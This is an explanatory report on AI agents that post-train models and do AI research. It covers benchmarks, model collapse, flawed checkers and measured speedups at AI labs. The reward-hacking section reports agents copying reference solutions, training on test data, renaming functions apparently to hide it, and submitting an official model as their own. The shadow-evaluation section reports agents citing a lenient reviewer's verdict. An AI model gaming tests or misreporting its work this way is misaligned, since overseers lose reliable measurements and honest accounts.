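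In the third round, the agents found ways to raise the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. This raised the overall internal score to a record but barely changed the contest score. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the contest score did not. The plan for the fourth round was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the contest score.

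Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery by the system, and as more important than the ranking. It is a real achievement, but people had already given the planning agent fixed instructions to treat the contest score as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. Without a better measure for comparison, the system would have had no evidence that its internal test was unreliable.

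The work is also not a recursive loop, because the resulting model solves puzzles and did not replace the agents that trained it. Shi and colleagues ran only one campaign, on one contest. They have since used the same system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights, which shows that it runs at that size, but they had no human result to compare with.

### Agents against human teams

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison. An agent gets a base model, which has only been pretrained, and has ten hours on one powerful chip to make it as good as possible at one test. The agent has internet access but no starter code or data. Pairing each of four base models, which have up to about four billion weights, with each of seven tests gives 28 assignments. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and a language model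 checks the runs for cheating.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, fixed a loading failure caused by a missing file, and used the remaining time for a slightly larger run. Gemma's score on the test rose from 0 to 37.3%, and the agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

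The overall score weights each test by

w = 1 / (official score − base score)

and then scales the weights to add up to 1. The "official" scores belong to the versions of the same models that the developers' own teams post-trained. A test on which those teams gained little therefore counts for more. In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official models and 7.5% for the untouched base models.

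Much of the agents' early progress came from fixing the format of answers. Base models often score below their ability because they reply in the wrong format, and they reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% just by teaching models to follow instructions and present answers properly. Going further probably requires reinforcement learning, imitation of stronger models, or new methods.

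By November 2026 agents had passed that mark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 39.0% for a team of agents built on the open model GLM-5.2, and 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its ordinary coding scaffold. The benchmark's rules had changed slightly since March, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the best agent in September 2025 had scored 9.9%. None of these agents used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the gap between agents and the human teams may already be smaller.

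Human teams and agents each have an advantage in this comparison. The developers may have spent thousands of chip-hours on an official model, while the agent had ten. But the agent trains for a single test, and an official model has to be good at everything from conversation to safety. Agents can therefore beat official models at narrow tasks. One agent trained Gemma to 89% on function calling (turning a request into a correct command for another program), while Google's version scored 67%. This doesn't mean that an agent could have produced Google's general-purpose model.

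Agents also search less widely than a good research team would. In the March tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and only Claude-based agents added reinforcement learning with GRPO. *TrainExplorer* addresses this with a planning agent that lists possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. The system then changes one part of the training process at a time to isolate the effect of each change. With the same underlying model, it switched methods in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary scaffold, and scored 7.3 points higher.

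Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, instead changed the agent's weights. They turned published research into 281 practice assignments in post-training and recorded strong models working on them. Training on the best recordings raised a 35-billion-weight model's score on PostTrainBench from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 under the same conditions. So a model can learn from examples to get better at training models. But the examples came from stronger models, and Gao and colleagues have not yet had their model train its own successor. That experiment would show whether a model that is better at training others can produce a successor that is better at it still, and it looks feasible with models of this size.

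### Training on unchecked output

Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and a new model learns only from a thousand texts that the old model wrote. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a model is trained only on its predecessor's output, and that output never mentions a rare disease, the new model won't learn about the disease and can't pass that knowledge on to the next one. Other rare things are permanently lost in the same way. Mistakes also accumulate, because each model is trained on its predecessor's errors as if they were facts.

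This degradation is called model collapse. *NOVA* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by repeatedly training models on generated data. Later work found it in several kinds of model. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), image generators visibly deteriorate and code models get worse, while language models can stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate, which makes the damage harder to notice.

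The main reply came the same year from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that the damage is much smaller if developers keep the real data and add generated data to it. In the example above, the original texts about the disease would still be in the training set. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) gives a similar summary of later theory, in which the outcome depends on how good the starting model was, how much real data remains, and how the amount of training data changes over time, as well as on repetition.

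Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable, but warns that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse. These findings may be compatible, since training can be stable and still level off at lower performance than training on real data alone.

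Checking the output is the other remedy. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which generated data that passed a check worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the entire human-written dataset. Generated data that passes a check can be better than human data because people make mistakes too, and because a model can produce many more examples than people would write.

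But a set of correct answers can still be too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that a perfect checker would stabilise repeated training, while one based on only a small, unrepresentative sample of the world throws out the variety that training needs. *NOVA* proves that if training keeps favouring the kinds of answer that passed early on, a model can permanently stop trying other kinds. In the paper's mathematical setting, continuing to draw some attempts from the original, broader model is enough to prevent this.

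An AI company that keeps its archive of human text can probably avoid outright collapse. A loss of variety is harder to rule out, and the self-play systems had a similar loss even though their exercises had a checker. Checking for right answers also doesn't stop a model from passing on other traits through the training data it generates.

### What a flawed checker teaches

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the share of right attempts that a checker accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The proportion of accepted attempts that are right is then

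pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a model trains on its own answers after a checker filters them, accepting 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model solves 30% of the problems, 79% of the accepted answers are right, which makes a good training set. If it solves only 1%, 8% of the accepted answers are right. A self-improving system has to work on problems at the edge of its ability, so it needs a better checker as the problems get harder.

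Reinforcement learning makes a flawed checker more harmful because the share of wrong answers that pass does not stay constant. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so training makes the trick behind it more common, and the model can learn reward hacking.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how an agent built by Poolside, a company that makes coding models, cheated on tests. The agent discovered that the test environments still contained each project's version history, including the reference solution, and copied the answer. Deleting the history was easy, but doing so exposed other tricks, and Poolside concluded that repairing tests could not stop all of them. An agent needs a command line and web search to do its job, and these also give it many ways to cheat. Poolside found similar behaviour in other popular models.

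A flawed checker does not always have this effect. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole, built to study how models learn to cheat. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to apply a trick learned on one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models transferred tricks much more readily when the group trained them on examples. Nobody can yet predict which models will learn to cheat.

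Agents that train other models also cheat. Rank and colleagues counted 23 cases across five agents in which training data contained test material. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs, and once renamed functions from the test, apparently to hide where they came from. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the official model as its own work. Some cases look more like errors. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used an online dataset that was labeled "train" but contained the test questions.

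These runs did not change the agents' own weights. They could affect the next generation of agents if someone used them as training examples, so Gao and colleagues removed the cheating they detected from the recordings. They also compared ways of choosing recordings, using a shorter version of the benchmark where 0 is the base model's level and 100 is the official model's. Keeping every run that had improved the target model gave a score of 26.1. Keeping runs without known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing settings without looking at any failures, gave 30.7. Requiring both gave 53.3, so checking only the final result missed much of what made a run worth learning from.

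### Which skills have reliable checkers

The results of *TrainExplorer* can be used to compare skills by how PostTrainBench grades their answers. The last column divides the agents' gain over the base models by the gain the developers' own teams achieved.

| Skill | How PostTrainBench grades it | Base | Agents | Official | Share of official gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Exact match | 1.5% | 92.0% | 85.0% | 108% |
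| School mathematics | Exact match | 20.4% | 78.5% | 87.0% | 87% |
| Graduate science | Multiple choice | 8.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 84% |
| Short Python functions | Running the code | 12.8% | 59.0% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Health advice | Another model's judgement | 9.5% | 30.9% | 43.3% | 63% |
| Creative writing | Another model's judgement | 1.3% | 34.7% | 70.2% | 49% |
| Contest mathematics | Exact match | 1.7% | 11.4% | 29.2% | 35% |

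Agents recover most of the official gain when a program can grade the answer, and less when a model has to judge it. The science result is weaker than it looks because much of the gain may come from learning to choose one of the four options, and guessing among them would score 25%.

Contest mathematics is an exception. Its answers are as easy to check as those of school arithmetic, but small models hardly ever get them right, so even with a reliable checker there are few successes to learn from. Gao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Their practice assignments included plenty of hard mathematics, but agents rarely improved a model at it, so almost none of those runs passed the filter.

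The most reliable checkers are programs that verify formal proofs, which accept almost no wrong ones. Tests for ordinary code are less reliable because they cover only some of what a program should do. For writing and advice, the checker is usually a model with a list of criteria, or even the same model judging its own answers, which is known as self-reward. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, reported in September 2026 that when a model is trained against such a list, the judge's scores can rise while the true quality falls unnoticed. It says that a small change inspired by dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training, reduces the problem and adds almost no overhead.

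Even an answer key may not be enough to catch unsound reasoning. Scale Labs tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases and found that up to one in five of a system's correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case write-up had explicitly ruled out. A checker that looked only at the verdict would have rewarded those answers along with the sound ones.

AI research includes every kind of work in the table. A program can confirm that new training code runs, and a test can show whether the resulting model scores higher. But a test can stop measuring the right thing, as had happened when the third round of A-Evolve-Training produced a record score. It may take months and many expensive experiments to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and by then it is hard to tell which decision led to the result.

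## Whether AI can do the research that improves AI

The agents that post-trained other models started with a test and had to raise the score on it, whereas a researcher first has to decide what is worth finding out. In the earlier example of a company whose model fails at long mathematical problems, someone has to pick that weakness to work on (choosing a question), guess that rewarding useful intermediate steps would help (forming a hypothesis), and plan a comparison that could prove the guess wrong (designing an experiment). Then someone has to write and run the code and interpret the result, because a small gain may be luck. If the idea has failed, the researcher may need a better experiment or a completely different approach.

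Writing and running the code is engineering, and skill at most of the rest of AI research is called research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste, for choosing a problem, and tactical taste, for choosing how to approach it. AI systems are strongest at engineering and weakest at strategic taste. Two careful studies from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions about the steps in between.

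### Code, and how long a task AI can finish

By late 2026, AI often wrote better code than experts when a program could grade the result. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program before a hidden test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

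The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length means the time a human expert needs, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish such a task in minutes. METR has people and models attempt the same software tasks, then fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

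p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
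| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours |

The value for Mythos comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the others come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The later values are very uncertain. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made the limit of its ability difficult to measure, and METR's range for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. People usually summarize the chart by saying that horizons double every four months. At that rate, GPT-5's three-hour horizon would have grown to about eight and a half hours by February 2026, which is well inside the range for Opus 4.6, so the apparent jump may be a statistical accident.

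The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons to allow for this, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow, which would put Mythos's horizon anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

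Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart badly overstates what agents can do in real research. OpenAI's figures support Naam's claim, since its agents still failed slightly more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and OpenAI estimated success on its staff's actual work, but a gap this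 large is probably real.

METR has responded with harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated chart on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tests as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

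### Two questions from unpublished papers

Most earlier benchmarks of research skill used automatic graders. MLE-Bench reused 75 machine-learning competitions, and RE-Bench consisted of seven research engineering problems. Other projects submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review, and in 2025 one of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. But peer review depends partly on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

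In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

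They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured, and how well people can control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. A model that predicts illness from hospital records could need such a warning if the hospital began to treat a different population.

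Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of credits for using the model, further credits for experiments on rented chips, and access to the web. It could start subagents and get reviews of its drafts from a separate copy of the model and from three AI reviewing services. People intervened three times, to repair a fault in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

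The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and both papers' authors recognised them as similar to their own early ideas.

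The agents ran into trouble when they had to judge those ideas. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. A quick test of one gave some positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Its planned main finding later failed a test, and it wrote a paper about a negative result. The detector agent tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, mostly based on data it had artificially altered. It had more than 100 hours left but settled on arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

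In fifteen rounds of revision, the copy of the model that reviewed the two agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started over. They gave more weight to one lenient reviewing service, and both cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions about length, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit, which would have meant rejection without review.

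The agents did at least drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent had caught all five.

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median answer was 30%. If that had been the true chance for each paper, both would still have failed about half the time:

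(1 − 0.3)² = 0.49

The agents' logs are better evidence because the same mistakes recur in them. The mistakes appeared again when the team gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold. That agent did find real data to test its ideas on, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and began to scale up a solution only when most of the money was gone.

Other features of the design may have counted against the agents. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but the team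 could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reported a much better result for AI on a narrower question, tactical taste measured separately from coding. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, but it must leave running them to a fixed coding agent that uses Opus 4.8. A human expert can take the model's place, and the coding agent is not told whether it is working for a human or a model.

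The eight tasks are secret, so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one. The researcher gets a pool of about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million of them to train a very small language model. The score is the trained model's average error on clean text, with every language counting equally. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the pool has only 12 million in Zulu, so the researcher would have to repeat the Zulu text four or five times. That might be worthwhile, or adding more text in another language might help more. Much of the pool is also spam and cookie notices, and filtering it too strictly would leave even less Zulu. The researcher can run experiments to compare these choices, but has only 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which must be used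 within a 120-hour period.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the subject first, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the better or best attempt became the yardstick. The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours to reach a score / model's chip-hours to reach the same score

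where the score is the final result of whichever did worse. If the expert ends at a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best human attempts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier has a wide margin of error, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks, and the trend across 20 models is more reliable than any single figure. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration. The recent acceleration is therefore limited to how quickly models reach a good solution.

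The transcripts also show weaknesses in how Anthropic's Fable 5.1 interpreted results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it was less able to tell luck from progress. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through an experiment unless the code was faulty.

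Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which reduces the number that need to be run. Jaffe and Sherburn had models use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models closed half of the gap between the accuracy of simply assuming that the last score will repeat and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

### Why the results differ

Opus 5.5 is newer and stronger than Opus 4.8, but this explains only part of the difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84, with a range from 0.45 to 1.78. So a model roughly level with the best experts on TasteVal failed badly on the two unpublished papers.

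The agents had about the same time in both studies, five days in one and six in the other, but the people had very different amounts. TasteVal's experts worked within the same limits as the models, while the NeurIPS papers had taken months of human work. An agent could match what an expert does in a week and still fall far short of what the expert would do in half a year.

Feedback probably matters more. In TasteVal, the researcher sees a score for every solution it submits, on data of the same kind as the final test. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to work out for themselves what would count as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid both the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts used for comparison had seen their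 scores, so these figures understate how the models would do against experts who hadn't.

Both models responded by building their own tests, and the newer one did it better. Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data that resembled what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Models seem to be getting better at building their own tests, a skill the detector agent lacked when it relied on artificial data.

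The choice of judge also affects the result. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let ordinary coding agents carry out the whole research process, from finding an idea to writing the paper. According to the paper's web page, an AI service called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, compared with 5.59 for a sample of human papers that a leading conference had accepted. These scores are poor evidence that AI research is nearly at the human level, because the same service was lenient enough to recommend accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluations.

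### Where new ideas come from

An agent that only adjusts known methods may eventually run out of improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had a language model sort 540 of the final solutions by originality. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contained something new to the literature. None of the 540 qualified as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs.

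This may not be a limit specific to AI, because the experts did not invent any solutions. Of theirs, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed and 8% were modified. Perhaps 40 chip-hours are too few for invention, or these tasks do not require it. Either way, Opus 5.5 could beat the experts without inventing anything.

Originality should matter more where people have already found the easy improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to reduce it further. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The contest's organizer considered about 70% of the AI's ideas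 usable, but many of them not very original.

METR used the contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The best model's horizon was $3,300, but this figure depends on METR's very uncertain estimate that volunteers need about $2,500 worth of work for each one per cent of improvement.

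In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has found methods that people had not. For example, AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices uses one fewer multiplication than a general method that had stood since 1969.

So language models can do more than recombine published methods. But a proof can show that an algorithm always works, so a model can go through a thousand bad ideas without running an experiment. Nobody can prove that a new training method will produce a better model. Someone has to train a model with it, and even then the score varies by chance, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. People had also chosen the matrix problem, so AlphaEvolve did not need the strategic taste to pick a problem worth solving.

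Success in mathematics should therefore carry over to some parts of AI research better than others. It should carry over well to improving the routines that chips run during training, because a program can check a routine's answers and time it within seconds. AlphaEvolve sped up one such routine, a kernel used to train Gemini. Mathematical ability can also help a model form better hypotheses about training data or a model's behaviour, but testing them takes as long as before. TasteVal's count of inventions dates from October 2026, and later models may be more inventive in experiments too.

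### Choosing the question

People chose the questions in both the shadow evaluations and TasteVal. METR's November tests came closer to testing strategic taste by having models design new evaluations of AI, as METR's own researchers do. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Only METR judged the designs, and it may have fixed views about what makes a good evaluation, but it is hard to explain the lack of even one useful design that way.

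Training a model to choose well between research proposals is difficult because experienced researchers disagree about which choices are good. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In each pair, the right answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Although Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree, it estimates that human researchers agree with the answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preferred proposal may also produce nothing useful when somebody tries it.

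Poor research taste matters because even the largest companies don't have enough compute for an agent to try every experiment. A researcher who can get the same result from half the experiments helps roughly as much as doubling the number of chips.

Taste may not remain an obstacle for long. On TasteVal, the multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training for this skill directly. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations also recognised flaws that the agents failed to fix. If AI reviews are reliable, a company could use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, and models might learn taste the way they learned to code. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the reviews are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

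Strategic taste may also matter less than it seems, because people can keep choosing the questions while AI does more of the other work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement at Anthropic, where researchers remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant. Much AI progress may also come from work with a clear score, such as making training faster, and agents are already good at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research of the kind they tested. If only a small part does, AI could speed up most of the work long before it can choose good research questions.

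## How much AI already speeds up AI development

A company can describe AI's part in its research by the share of its code that AI writes, the share of research tasks that AI leads, or how fast its models improve. Only the last measure shows whether AI development has sped up, though it doesn't show why.

### A project of 100 days

Suppose a team needs 100 days to find, test and install an improvement to post-training. An AI then does 90% of the coding, and people spend six days checking its code.

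| Work | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to try and interpreting results | 30 | 30 |
| Writing code | 20 | 2 |
| Checking the AI's code | 0 | 6 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 88 |

AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team works only 100/88, or 1.14, times as fast. Even if AI wrote flawless code instantly, the team would save only 20 days and work 1.25 times as fast.

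The share of tasks that AI leads can mislead in the same way. If the company divides the project into ten tasks, and the AI leads four that used to take two days each, the company can truthfully report that AI leads 40% of the tasks, even though those four made up only 8% of the project's original time.

These shares can also understate what AI contributes. If the AI suggested better experiments and the team needed only half as many, the wait would fall from 50 days to 25, and the whole project would take 63 days. The team would then be 1.59 times as fast as at the start, even though the share of AI-written code would be the same.

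### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts production code that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share of production code, because the records have gaps and ordinary code-generating programs wrote some of the remaining lines.

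The amount of code produced is a better measure of the speedup than the share written by AI, since a company could have AI write nearly all its code and produce no more than before. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of this was work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Counting it as four years saved would exaggerate the gain, because Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to work on it for that long.

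Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, every economic model Kwa used gives a gain of more than two from coding agents alone. A common model of this general kind is

output = code^s × (other work)^(1 − s)

where s is the importance of coding relative to everything else a researcher does. If the code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output doubles when s is one third, because the cube root of 8 is 2. When s is one fifth, output rises only 1.5 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

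The assumption about quality is at least plausible for 2026. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. It is less clear whether Claude's code is as concise. A model can write 300 lines where a person would have written 100, and counting lines would make this look like a threefold gain.

More code also takes more time to check, such as the six extra days in the example. Anthropic found that its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, and now a separate Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change. A test on past changes found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's public chatbot.

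Engineers seem to correct Claude less often. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview of the debate about recursive self-improvement, Claude's success rate on open-ended problems at Anthropic rose from less than 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. On substantial but better-defined tasks, it rose from under 40% to over 80%. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The mix of tasks also changes over time.

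### Research tasks at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure is one of a set of measures that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to update regularly. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it.

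Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of the company's research, which means doing more than collaborating without having to work alone. Claude is not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured, Anthropic says. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research in August, and about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The announcement can therefore give very different impressions of AI's role, depending on which finding is quoted.

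The share that Claude leads had been 1% in March. A modest improvement could have caused this steep rise within a few months if many tasks were just below the level that counts as leading, so Claude did not necessarily become 26 times as useful. The result also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Epoch AI calls its list a first attempt and has asked for corrections, since it may have described some tasks wrongly or left others out.

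OpenAI used Epoch AI's framework to classify the work its own agents do. Between January and August 2026, the agents' work increased at every stage of research, mostly in writing code and running experiments, while high-level planning remained rare. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

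OpenAI also measures how much its agents work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents in the research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, they had still put in less than people did. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, so they include the time agents spend on bad ideas.

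The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research progress, because a change to training usually has to work in a trial run before a company adopts it. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, but researchers also had more compute, which would have let them run more experiments anyway. OpenAI's agents still fail at most attempts to launch a training run, and people decide which results to pursue and which systems to scale up. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

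### Developers who felt faster

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. By autumn, users of the company's best internal model estimated the gain at about twelve times on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates require people to imagine how much they would have done without AI, and a well-known experiment suggests they are bad at this.

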